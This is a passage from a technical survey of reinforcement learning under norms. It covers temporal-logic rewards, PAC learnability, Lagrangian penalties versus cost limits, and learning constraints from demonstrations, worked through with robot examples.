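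But the two conditions can conflict. Suppose the robot must visit the charger infinitely often and a public corridor only finitely often, and the corridor is the only way from its office to the charger. The reward at the charger is 1 per step, the penalty in the corridor is 100, and the discount factor is 0.99. Crossing once and then staying at the charger has a return of $-100 + 99 = -1$, so the robot does better by staying in its office and never charging. A higher discount factor solves this, but a larger penalty brings the problem back, so no pair of separate thresholds is enough.

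Hahn and colleagues showed in 2018 that the method and a later extension of it can miss the best policy and underestimate the probability of satisfying the rule. For example, suppose the robot must eventually settle in either the east wing or the west wing. A lift takes it to one of them at random, and it cannot cross to the other. Each reward function covers only one wing, and in the other wing the robot gets the same penalty whether it settles or wanders in and out. Both trained policies may therefore obey the rule on only half of their runs, although a robot that settles wherever the lift takes it always obeys.

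Hahn and colleagues switched to limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which have no bad transitions and accept a sequence if it takes certain good transitions infinitely often. As Alur and colleagues describe the resulting scheme, each good transition has a probability of $1-\lambda$ of leading to an end state that the agent tries to reach. A run with infinitely many good transitions is certain to reach it. With $\lambda = 0.99$, a run with only ten good transitions has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching it, which is a small error. But a run that takes a thousand good transitions before failing almost always reaches it too, and so counts as a success. Avoiding this requires a $\lambda$ much closer to 1, and how close depends on the transition probabilities.

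Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a scheme with two discount factors, $\gamma_1 < \gamma_2 < 1$. The agent gets a reward of $1-\gamma_1$ in the automaton's accepting states, where $\gamma_1$ applies, and nothing elsewhere, where $\gamma_2$ applies. If a robot starts in an accepting state and returns every $k$ steps, its return is

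$$\frac{1-\gamma_1}{1-\gamma_1\gamma_2^{\,k-1}},$$

which approaches 1 as $\gamma_2$ does. Take $\gamma_1 = 0.99$ and $k = 100$. With $\gamma_2 = 0.9999$ the return is only 0.51, less than that of a robot with a 60 per cent chance of always being in an accepting state and a 40 per cent chance of never being in one. With $\gamma_2 = 0.999999$ the return is 0.99, and the reliable robot wins. Longer gaps would again require a higher $\gamma_2$.

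In the 2018 scheme, rewards arrive so late that training needs long episodes. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with a scheme equivalent to a discounted payoff with a biased discount. The new scheme makes rewards more frequent but doesn't specify how high the parameters must be. Alur and colleagues note that in practice people pick a large default value. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* still describes the choice of these parameters as unclear.

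### Which rules an agent can learn from finite experience

Even with an exact translation, an agent may need unlimited experience to find a good policy. The usual standard is that an algorithm be probably approximately correct (PAC). For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, it must find an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy with probability at least $1-\delta$ after a finite number of samples. That number may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

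Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that the first $H$ steps determine whether it is true, for some fixed $H$. For example, "the light is on for the first two steps" is finitary, but formulas that use "always", "eventually" or "again and again" generally are not.

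The proof uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. In one, the first of two actions leads to the goal with a probability of $p$ per attempt, and the second leads to a trap with the same probability. In the other environment the actions are swapped. All other attempts leave the agent where it was. Until the agent sees one of the rare transitions, it can only guess which action is right, and it sees none in $N$ attempts with a probability of at least $(1-p)^N$. An algorithm that works in both environments therefore needs

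$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 160 samples when $p$ is 0.01, and 1.6 million when $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ can be as small as we like, no fixed number is enough.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every non-finitary formula by showing that each has an infinite sequence on which, however long the agent has followed it, some continuation would reverse the final verdict. They label the two environments so that the rare transition determines whether the agent follows the sequence or such a continuation. Conversely, finitary formulas are learnable because they reduce to rewards over a fixed number of steps.

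Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms, including those of Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt and their colleagues. In one test, they varied $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how many samples an algorithm needed to find a nearly optimal policy 90 per cent of the time. The number rose steeply as $p$ fell, so someone who doesn't know $p$ can't tell when to stop training.

This result does not apply to discounted objectives, because they effectively have a deadline. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, prove that an objective is learnable if, for every $\varepsilon$, there is a horizon $H$ such that runs with the same first $H$ steps differ in score by at most $\varepsilon$. Discounted reward machines have this property. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the horizon is 917 steps for a discount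 factor of 0.99, and 11,508 for 0.999. Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme is also learnable for any fixed pair of discount factors, but the agent then learns to maximise the discounted score, which agrees with the rule only if the factors are high enough for that environment.

### Learning in the limit

Without a PAC guarantee, an algorithm can still converge to an optimal policy if it runs forever. Le and colleagues gave the first proof of this for LTL rules. Their algorithm translates the rule into a limit-average reward machine and then solves a series of discounted problems. In round $k$, the discount factor is $1-1/k$, the tolerance is $1/k$ and the permitted failure probability is $1/k^2$. With probability 1, every policy after some round is optimal, but the algorithm cannot detect when it has reached that round.

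*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns "eventually" rules without converting them into rewards. The method extends to every ω-regular rule, because each one reduces to reaching the part of the product where the agent can satisfy it with certainty. PAC learning becomes possible if the agent knows the smallest non-zero transition probability, so the algorithm guesses it. In stage $k$ the guess, the tolerance and the permitted failure probability are all $1/2^k$. Eventually the guess is low enough and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. From then on, any policy within the tolerance of optimal must be exactly optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

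Le and colleagues' 2024 theorem already has the same form as this guarantee of eventual exact optimality, though Palasamudram and colleagues present theirs as stronger. The new part of their result ties the required stage to two properties of the environment, its smallest transition probability and the gap between policies. They also give a lower bound on that gap, but it can be extremely small. For six states, two actions and probabilities in multiples of 0.1, the bound guarantees success only from about stage 116.

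In practice the algorithm did far better. On nine standard benchmarks, the policy settled at a median of stage 2. But on one of them, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the achievable probability only began to converge around stage 16, so the agent had a good policy long before it had evidence of this. The paper also contrasts its method with a 2025 algorithm by Majumdar and others, whose guarantee on regret still permits infinitely many suboptimal policies.

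In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn during a single endless run, without resets. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and they consider only absolute liveness rules, which no finite stretch of behaviour can break, such as "Inspect the fire exit again and again". Combining the environment with an automaton can create states from which there is no way back, so they construct reward machines that avoid this. A second version of their method maximises an average task reward among the policies that satisfy the rule.

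A prohibition such as "never enter the kitchen" is not an absolute liveness rule, since a single visit breaks it. Kazemi and colleagues note that putting "eventually" in front of any satisfiable rule produces an absolute liveness rule. But "eventually, never enter the kitchen again" allows any finite number of visits, so adding "eventually" changes the prohibition considerably.

### Norms learned from finite data

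People's and robots' demonstrations are finite too. A record of 1,000 steps with no visit to the kitchen fits "never enter the kitchen" and "do not enter the kitchen in the first 1,000 steps" equally well. A robot with a 0.3 per cent chance of entering at each step would also produce such a record about one time in 20, yet over an endless run it is certain to enter. If a program returns $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{kitchen}$, the "always" comes from how the program chooses among formulas, for instance by taking the shortest, and not from the data.

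The rule also determines what a finite test can establish. One visit to the kitchen proves that the robot broke a prohibition, but no finite record without a visit proves that it will always comply. For an "eventually" rule, arrival proves compliance, but a long delay does not prove a violation. For an "again and again" rule, no finite record can prove either compliance or violation, so an evaluator cannot count wrong verdicts on recorded runs without adding a deadline.

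A stated horizon makes the comparison easier. An evaluator could test "no visit to the kitchen within 1,000 steps" and "an inspection in every block of 50 steps, up to step 1,000". Both rules are finitary, so the PAC guarantees apply, and an undiscounted reward machine can express them exactly. A horizon also changes the norm. With a horizon of 10 steps, the short route to the dock scores 0.9 and the 20-step route scores 0. This deadline is explicit in the rule, whereas a discount factor of 0.95 has a similar effect without an explicit deadline. Repeating the test with several horizons would show whether the ranking of the learners depends on the horizon chosen.

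Evaluators who know the transition probabilities of their test environment can also use graph algorithms to compute the highest achievable probability of satisfying a rule with no deadline, as Hahn and colleagues explain. They can similarly calculate the probability for each learner's policy, without sampling or discounting. But the policies still come from training, so two programs that inferred identical rewards from the same demonstrations could get different scores just because one trained its policy with a discount factor of 0.95 and the other with 0.999.

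## When can a penalty replace a limit on cost?

A designer can turn a cost limit into a reward by multiplying the cost by a fixed weight and subtracting this penalty from the task's reward. No Markovian reward can reproduce a cost limit's whole ranking of policies, but a penalty could still be useful if the best policy under it were also the best policy within the limit. This depends on the kind of limit, and a penalty that works in one environment may fail in another.

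### From a limit to a weight

The standard method, Lagrangian relaxation, combines the reward and the limit in one function. Let $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ be the expected total reward and cost of a policy, and $b$ the limit. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. The step from the limit to a penalty goes as follows:

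1. Fix a policy and choose the $\lambda$ that makes $L$ smallest. If the policy respects the limit, $\lambda = 0$ does this, and $L$ equals $J_r$. If the policy exceeds the limit, raising $\lambda$ pushes $L$ down without bound.
2. The policy with the best worst case is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that respect the limit. So the original problem is the same as $\max_\pi \min_\lambda L$.
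3. Reverse the order to get $\min_\lambda \max_\pi L$. For a fixed $\lambda$, $L$ is the expected return of the reward $r - \lambda c$, plus a constant $\lambda b$ that does not affect the choice of policy. The inner problem is now an ordinary MDP with a penalty.

Reversing the order leaves the optimal value unchanged if some policy stays strictly below the limit. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) cites this result, known as strong duality, and a bound on the multiplier. If a policy has reward $J_0$ and stays below the limit by a margin $\xi$, and the best permitted reward is $J^*$, the best multiplier is at most $(J^* - J_0)/\xi$.

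Nobody has to guess the multiplier, because a program can adjust it during training:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - b)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The weight goes up after a policy that exceeds the limit and down after one that has room to spare.

### An example with one decision

Suppose a robot makes a single choice. A fast action has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, a safe action has neither, and the expected cost may be at most 0.3. If the robot takes the fast action with probability $q$, its reward is $10q$ and its cost is $q$. The best permitted policy is $q = 0.3$, with a reward of 3. The Lagrangian is

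$$L = 10q - \lambda(q - 0.3) = (10 - \lambda)\,q + 0.3\lambda.$$

| Weight $\lambda$ | Fast action after the penalty | Best policy | Largest value of $L$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2 | always fast | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0 | all policies tie | 3 |
| 12 | −2 | never fast | 3.6 |

The smallest number in the last column is 3, which equals the best permitted reward. The multiplier bound is also exact, since the safe action has a reward of 0 and a margin of 0.3, and $3/0.3 = 10$. But no weight makes taking the fast action 30 per cent of the time the only best policy. Below 10 the robot always takes the fast action, and above 10 it never does. At 10 all policies tie, including always taking the fast action, which has a cost more than three times the limit.

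Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call it the "scalarization fallacy" to think that one can solve a constrained MDP by finding the best multiplier, adding up the rewards and solving the resulting MDP. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains that this can fail because an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises, while a constrained MDP may have only optimal policies that do. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, so knowing the opponent's strategy gives a player no reason to randomise. But not randomising is still a mistake, because the opponent can then adapt.

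Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) state in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every optimal policy of the constrained problem is also optimal for the reward with the best multiplier. A translation that preserves optimality needs the converse, that every optimal policy for that reward is also optimal under the limit.

A fixed penalty can fail even if the robot must always choose the same action. Szepesvári gives a reason for such a requirement: random decisions are hard to defend in practice, for example in self-driving cars, because they are difficult to explain and reproduce. If we add a careful action with a reward of 2 and a cost of 0.25, it becomes the best single action within the limit. With a penalty, it beats the safe action only if $\lambda$ is below 8 and the fast action only if $\lambda$ is above about 10.7, so no weight makes it the best choice.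 Forbidding randomness also makes the constrained problem harder, since just checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard.

As Bowling and colleagues objected, a cost limit can make the correct action depend on what happens in other possible runs. In another of Szepesvári's examples, an agent on the left can stay or cross to the right. Crossing counts −1 towards a requirement, starting on the right counts +1, and the average across runs must be at least 0. If half the runs start on the right, every agent on the left may cross. If 80 per cent start on the left, each agent there must stay with at least 75 per cent probability. If all runs start on the left, no agent may cross. An ordinary MDP has one policy that is best from every starting state, so no penalty can reproduce this dependence.

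### Letting the multiplier keep moving

A changing weight works in the one-decision example, even though a fixed weight fails. Suppose the robot faces the same choice repeatedly, always takes the better action for the current weight, and then updates the weight with a step size of 1. Each fast action raises the weight by 0.7 and each safe action lowers it by 0.3. Starting from zero, the robot takes the fast action 15 times, which brings the weight to 10.5. From then on, if the robot chooses the safe action in a tie, the weight moves between 9.7 and 10.6 in a ten-round cycle with three fast actions. Over each cycle, the average cost is 0.3 and the average reward is 3, although the robot does not follow the optimal policy in any round.

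Calvo-Fullana and colleagues turn this behaviour into a method. Their example is a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and should otherwise be at a base between them. Tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between the two available moves is optimal. With fixed weights, the robot either returns to the base as often as it can, stays in one region forever, or is indifferent among all policies. The method adds the multipliers to the state, so during training the robot learns what to do for every combination of position and multipliers. During use, the multipliers keep changing according to the update rule, so each one measures how far the robot has fallen behind on one requirement.

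They prove that, under mild conditions, the long-run averages then meet every requirement with probability one, and that the reward falls short of the best by no more than a margin that shrinks with the step size. In a larger simulation, a robot had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions. It met all the requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. As with the reward machines, the agent succeeds because its state includes a summary of the past, though here the summary is a number rather than one of finitely many machine states.

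Most training programs instead update the policy and the multiplier together in small steps and keep only the final policy. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single training run, the agent swung between walking normally and lying on the ground, so its final behaviour depended on when training stopped. Averaging over several runs hid these swings and made learning look stable. Storing past policies and choosing among them at random would solve the problem in theory, but this is impractical with large neural networks, and averaging the networks' parameters does not work. An evaluator who trains a policy from a learned cost limit could therefore get a good or bad score by chance.

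Several methods make the final policy itself converge:

- Moskovitz and colleagues use "optimistic" updates, which double the current gradient and subtract the previous one. They prove that this damps the swings, but only if both the policy and the multiplier use it.
- Ding and colleagues prove that one optimistic method approaches an optimal policy at a geometric rate, though the rate depends on the problem. If the designer also tightens the limit slightly, the final policy need not violate the original one at all.
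- Szepesvári recommends letting the multiplier change faster than the policy. In a simulation with one state and two actions this converged, while the reverse order, which Szepesvári found in nearly all papers with two speeds, left the policy swinging between extremes.

Ding and colleagues also analyse a method that adds a bonus for randomness, or entropy, to the reward, together with a small term for the multiplier. The bonus breaks the tie that causes the fallacy. With an entropy bonus of weight 1 in the one-decision example, the best policy for a penalty $\lambda$ takes the fast action with probability $1/(1 + e^{\lambda - 10})$. A fixed penalty of 10.85 makes this probability 30 per cent, as required. Liu and colleagues report that work on inverse constrained reinforcement learning commonly includes such a bonus, so the fallacy matters less there than in ordinary MDPs. But this penalty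 gives the required probability only when the bonus has a weight of 1. With a weight of 0.1, the same penalty reduces the probability of the fast action to about 0.02 per cent.

### Averages, single runs and absolute prohibitions

Without an entropy bonus, a fixed penalty can match a limit on expected cost only in special cases. If the best policy for the task already stays within the limit, a penalty weight of zero is enough. If the penalised reward has a single optimal policy at the best multiplier, that policy is also optimal under the limit. Moskovitz and colleagues add that a penalty comes close when the limit is near the highest or lowest attainable value, because one of the rewards then dominates. In the walker experiment, the swings occurred at intermediate limits.

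A limit on the cost of every run is a different norm from a limit on expected cost. Suppose the robot makes ten deliveries a day, each fast or safe with the same rewards and costs as before, and the total cost may never exceed 3. Its best policy is to make any three deliveries fast, for a reward of 30. A limit of 3 on the expected cost would also permit making all ten fast on 30 per cent of days. With a fixed penalty per fast delivery, the best policy is again to make all ten fast or none, unless the penalty makes every choice score the same.

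A reward machine can solve this by counting. With four states, it can record whether the robot has made zero, one, two or at least three fast deliveries that day, and penalize only fast deliveries beyond the third. Any penalty above 10 then works, so nobody has to find an exact weight. The original building's norm also has this form if its limit of 1 applies to every run. If costs are not whole numbers, the state has to contain the running total. The guarantee of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also holds for individual runs, but it covers only the long-run average, so it allows long stretches above the limit.

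An absolute prohibition is a limit of zero, and here a fixed penalty can succeed. In a finite environment where some policy never incurs the cost, compare the best such policy with each deterministic policy that does. The penalty has to exceed

$$\frac{\text{extra reward from the offending policy}}{\text{its expected cost}}$$

for all of them. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so some finite weight is large enough. In the one-decision example, any weight above 10 will do.

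The required weight depends on the environment. If the fast action incurs the cost only once in a thousand times, the penalty must exceed 10,000 to deter it, and if the chance is one in a million, it must exceed 10 million. An agent that does not know these probabilities cannot know whether its penalty is large enough. The multiplier bound does not help, because costs are never negative, so no policy stays below a limit of zero and the margin $\xi$ is zero. For the same reason, the update rule can only raise the multiplier, so the weight keeps growing until the violations stop.

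With an entropy bonus, no finite penalty enforces a prohibition completely. At a penalty of 20, the robot in the one-decision example still takes the fast action about once in 22,000 tries. In the models that Liu and colleagues describe, a demonstrator takes every feasible action with nonzero probability. A hard constraint removes an action from the available choices, whereas a penalty only makes it less likely. Scobee and Sastry (2019) prefer hard constraints in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a simple reward with a few hard constraints often describes an expert's behaviour more briefly than a complicated reward does.

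When every policy has some chance of a violation, no policy meets a limit of zero, so the limit is no more help in choosing between them than the reward of $-\infty$ was. A finite penalty still favours policies with lower expected cost.

### When the environment changes

In the two-route example of Liu and colleagues, a ban and a penalty explained the same demonstrations but led to different routes once the longer route lost value. Their general version shows that this can happen however large the penalty is. The short route is still worth 10, and the penalty on it is $1 + \eta$, where $\eta$ is any positive number. If the longer route's value falls from 9 to $9 - 2\eta$, the agent takes the short route, which is worth $9 - \eta$ after the penalty. A larger penalty fails only when the longer route loses more value. With a penalty of 100, the longer route's value would have to fall below −90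 before the agent switched.

The same thing happens when only the length of a detour changes. Suppose the penalty for crossing a laboratory is 5. If walking around it costs 2, the robot walks around. If a locked door raises the cost of the detour to 8, the robot crosses the laboratory, because 5 is less than 8. If crossing were banned, it would take the detour in both cases.

Whether that makes the ban the better translation depends on the norm. If the laboratory contains a radiation source, the robot should take the detour almost whatever it costs. But most people would ignore "keep off the grass" to reach someone who has collapsed, so a learner that returned a ban would transfer that norm wrongly. Demonstrations with a detour that costs 2 show only that the penalty is more than 2. To tell a penalty of 5 from a ban, the learner has to see what people do when the detour costs more than 5.

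Demonstrations of several tasks can help, but they can also show that no single penalty fits. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that two tasks under the same cost limit may have no shared penalty that makes both demonstrated policies optimal. In the one-decision example, suppose the fast action earns 10 in one task and 4 in another, and the expected cost may be at most 0.3 in both. The best policy in each task takes the fast action 30 per cent of the time. A penalty makes that policy optimal only if the two actions tie, which requires a penalty of exactly 10 in the first task and 4 in the second.

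Lindner and colleagues compared their constraint learner with three ways of learning a penalty through inverse reinforcement learning, using 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often the agent could visit certain cells. They tested the policies in the original setting, with new goals, and without the random moves that occurred in training. None of the three penalty learners produced safe policies, not even the one given each demonstrator's reward. The constraint learner's policies were safe in all the tests.

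In another test, at a simulated road junction, the learners saw demonstrations of cars turning left and right and then had to drive straight on. The penalty learners usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. They broke the limits much more often on the new task than on the old ones, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. The constraint learner stayed safe but needed around 200 demonstrations to drive well. When its optimiser found no permitted policy, it stood still before the junction.

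The safety guarantee in this work holds because a mixture of policies within a cost limit is also within the limit. The constraint learner therefore permits any policy whose expected visits are an average of the demonstrators' visits. This is correct when the true norm is a limit on expected cost, but not for norms about the past. If the demonstrators in the building always take either "laboratory, then store" or "corridor, then kitchen", the learner also permits the coin-tossing robot, which sometimes breaks the norm.

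### Learning a constraint or correcting the reward

Learning a constraint is more complicated than learning a reward, because the program has to adjust the cost function, the multiplier and the policy at the same time. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the multiplier is unnecessary. If the program may return any positive multiple of a cost function, it can learn $\lambda c$ as one function, and they prove that this simpler problem has the same optimal value. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can then hold the known task reward fixed and learn only a correction to it.

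Hugessen and colleagues tested this on five simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker and a swimmer, mostly with limits on where the body could go. They compared their method with an established constraint learner by Malik and others, measuring the reward before the first violation and the share of episodes with a violation. The improved version of their method did significantly better on all four summary statistics for reward and on three of the four for violations. The evidence for the simpler formulation itself is weaker, because the two methods used different algorithms to train the policy, and the constraint learner did badly when they rebuilt it with their own algorithm. They conclude that reward learning can compete, but don't claim that it is always better.

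Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, agree that the correction is easier to learn. Their upper bound on the number of samples is about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as large for constraints as for the correction, or 10,000 times for a discount factor of 0.99. Both are upper bounds, so they do not prove that a constraint learner needs that many more samples. The additional work comes from finding which actions would have earned a higher reward than the expert's, because the constraint must forbid them.

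Yue and colleagues then show that the additional samples can make a learned cost function safer than a correction in a new environment. If the constraint is hard, the cost function keeps the agent out of any forbidden state and action that the old and new environments share. A correction does not guarantee this, because higher rewards or different transition probabilities can offset it. They tested both in four small grids. The goal was worth 1 during learning and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the new versions, where random moves were also twice as frequent. The corrections converged faster in the original grids but led to unsafe policies in the new ones. The learned costs led to safe policies that earned about as much as the expert. If the constraint is soft, a learned cost function has no such guarantee either, but Yue and colleagues argue that it still withstands changes in the reward better than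 a correction does.

The two papers reuse the learned function in different ways, so they conflict less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues add the correction to the new reward without rescaling it, so a goal worth 15 times as much will easily outweigh it. Hugessen and colleagues propose treating the correction as a cost function in the new environment and learning a new multiplier for it. In that case, they see no loss from having learned it as a reward. They ran no transfer experiments, and Yue and colleagues' grid experiments do not test this proposal.

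Liu and colleagues had objected that such a conversion does not separate the cost from its multiplier. The learned reward has the form $r - \lambda^* c$, so subtracting the known task reward leaves $\lambda^* c$. Recovering $c$ requires knowing $\lambda^*$, and finding $\lambda^*$ amounts to solving the original constrained problem. This does not matter for an absolute prohibition, because a total cost of zero stays zero whatever the multiplier. That is the case for Hugessen and colleagues, who assume that the experts never violate the constraint and who push the learned cost of expert behaviour towards zero.

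For other limits, the scale is essential. Suppose a learner in the one-decision example returns a correction of −10 for the fast action, and the fast action earns 25 in a new task. If the correction is added to the reward, the fast action still earns 15, and the robot always takes it. If the correction is instead used as a cost of 10 with a limit of zero, the robot never takes the fast action. The right limit is 3, which is 10 times the original 0.3, but it cannot be worked out from the correction alone. One could estimate it from how often the demonstrators took the fast action, if they went right up to the limit.

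Reuse with a limit of zero also magnifies small errors. If a neural network assigns a cost of 0.01 to a harmless corridor, the cost will barely affect the robot's behavior as a penalty, but with a limit of zero the robot can never enter the corridor. A correction can also be a bonus. In the two-route example, a bonus of 1.5 on the longer route explains the expert's choice just as well as a penalty on the short one does, but it doesn't mark anything as forbidden. Hugessen and colleagues therefore encourage the learned costs to be positive, so that they can only discourage the agent.

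A test in a new environment should also count what the agent needlessly avoids. Yue and colleagues point out that a learner could stay safe by blocking every state and action outside the expert's trajectories, though it would earn less reward. An evaluator who counted only violations would score that learner as highly as one that had found the actual norm.

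## How can a learned cost be turned into a rule?

Constraint learners often return a cost function as a neural network or a long table of numbers, which is hard to read or compare with a formula. To get something more readable, researchers have set a threshold on the cost and described what lies above it, searched directly for a temporal-logic formula, or inferred a reward machine from the behaviour. What each method can find depends on how the learner explains the demonstrations.

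### Inferring a cost from demonstrations

Scobee and Sastry assume a demonstrator who knows the task's reward and usually, but not always, chooses well. In a deterministic environment, this maximum-entropy model gives a trajectory $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$ the probability

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')},$$

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories. A constraint $C$ is a set of forbidden state-action pairs, and it removes every trajectory that contains one of them from the sum. If none of $N$ demonstrations violates $C$, their likelihood is

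$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N \mid C) = \frac{\prod_i e^{R(\tau_i)}}{Z(C)^N}.$$

The numerator is the same for every such constraint, so the most likely constraint is the one with the smallest $Z(C)$. It removes the trajectories that the demonstrator would most probably have taken, but none that the demonstrator did take.

Suppose again that a kitchen delivery in the robot's building earns 3 and going through the laboratory saves time worth 2. Without a norm, the model predicts that the robot will go through the laboratory to the kitchen on 84 per cent of runs. If an observer watches a hundred runs and never sees the robot take that path, something is probably deterring it.

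With no restriction on $C$, the best answer is always to forbid every state-action pair that no demonstrator used. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only minimal constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature (such as the colour of a cell). They add these greedily:

1. For each candidate, calculate the probability that a demonstrator who did not know of it would violate it.
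2. Discard any candidate that a demonstration violates, and add the remaining one with the highest probability.
3. Recalculate and repeat. Stop when another constraint would hardly bring the predicted distribution of trajectories closer to the observed one.

Finding the best combination of constraints is NP-hard, but the greedy search always removes at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best combination of the same size.

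In a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, all the constraints the method found were correct, but it missed a forbidden diagonal move that led away from the goal, because that move would have been rare even if it were allowed. In recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, the method found enough of the obstacle to make walking through the rest unlikely, but it also included three cells that were not part of the obstacle. The demonstrations must contain no violations, because a single violation of a true constraint is enough for the method to discard it.

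Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to continuous movement, where nobody can check the candidates one by one. They train a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ whose output is near 1 for permitted pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones, and use $1-\zeta_\theta$ as the cost. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{current policy}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big],$$

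where $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ is the product of the outputs along the trajectory. Each update makes the demonstrators' choices look more permitted and the current policy's choices less so. The program then trains a new policy under the revised cost, an alternation that Liu and colleagues describe as common in the field. An extra term pushes the outputs towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

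### A cost on single transitions has no "after"

Both methods attach the cost to a state and an action, and Anwar and colleagues state in a footnote that their constraints do not depend on earlier states or actions. Neither method can therefore learn the norm about the laboratory. Each of the building's six transitions belongs to at least one permitted path. If the demonstrators use all three permitted paths, the greedy search has to discard every candidate and returns no constraint, even though the path it predicts for 84 per cent of runs never occurs. The neural network can lower its output for the move from the hall to the kitchen, but this also makes the demonstrated deliveries through the corridor less likely.

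Later processing can't recover the norm either. The move to the kitchen has the same cost after the laboratory as after the corridor, so a rule extracted from that cost can only have the form "never make any of these moves". The one partial exception is the previous section's limit of 1 on every run's total cost, which does express the norm. But a total doesn't record the order of events, and both of these methods assume a limit of zero, or very nearly zero in the neural version.

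The state therefore has to include history before the program learns the cost. If the state records whether the robot has been in the laboratory, "in the kitchen, laboratory visited" becomes a separate state. No demonstrator ever enters it, and forbidding it removes the whole 84 per cent, so the greedy search selects it first. Scobee and Sastry suggest that their algorithm, which already tracks the features accumulated along a trajectory, could be extended to constraints on the past, but they leave this to future work.

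The list of candidate rules can also include rules that depend on history. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) defines a norm as a function that classifies an agent's whole history as compliant or not. Its obligations have a trigger, a required result and a deadline. For example, cleaners who find the river more than 30 per cent polluted must clean it within 20 steps. But its prohibitions apply to single transitions, so the laboratory norm would not be on the list unless the state already recorded the visit.

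### Describing the forbidden region

The first method extracts a readable rule from a finished cost function. The program marks every transition whose cost exceeds a threshold as forbidden, attaches the available labels to each transition, and fits a decision tree that separates the forbidden transitions from the rest. Each branch that ends in "forbidden" is a list of conditions joined by "and", and joining these branches with "or" gives the rule.

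The threshold removes any difference in severity. Suppose the learned cost is 0.9 for entering the kitchen contaminated and 0.4 for crossing a wet floor. A threshold of 0.5 permits crossing the wet floor, while a threshold of 0.3 forbids it as strictly as entering the kitchen contaminated. The labels also limit the rule. If the cost is high within half a metre of a machine in the hall, but the labels only name rooms, the tree must forbid either the whole hall or none of it.

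Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, skip the learned cost and fit a tree to the demonstrations. The tree encloses the demonstrators' measurements in boxes, and the rule forbids everything outside them. In a small example, an agent walks around an obstacle from one corner of a square to the opposite corner, and the resulting formula has six clauses. Most of these clauses only describe places where the demonstrators had no reason to go. Baert and colleagues therefore train an agent under the formula, record how often it violates each clause, and delete the clauses it rarely violates. In the example, only one clause remains, and it forbids an area that the agent has an incentive to cross.

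In simulations where robots had to reach a goal or push a box while avoiding hazards, agents trained with the method came close to the experts in both reward and violations. In a driving simulator based on recordings from German motorways, the method's agent left the road less often and had fewer collisions than one with a hand-written reward.

The motorway formula also shows why readability is useful. It contains sensible speed limits and minimum distances, but its last clause effectively forces a car to move left when the next lane is clear, which Baert and colleagues doubt is desirable. Deeper trees fit the demonstrations more tightly, so they forbid more harmless situations that happened not to occur. Every clause concerns a single moment, since Baert and colleagues leave temporal logic to future work.

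### Searching for a formula

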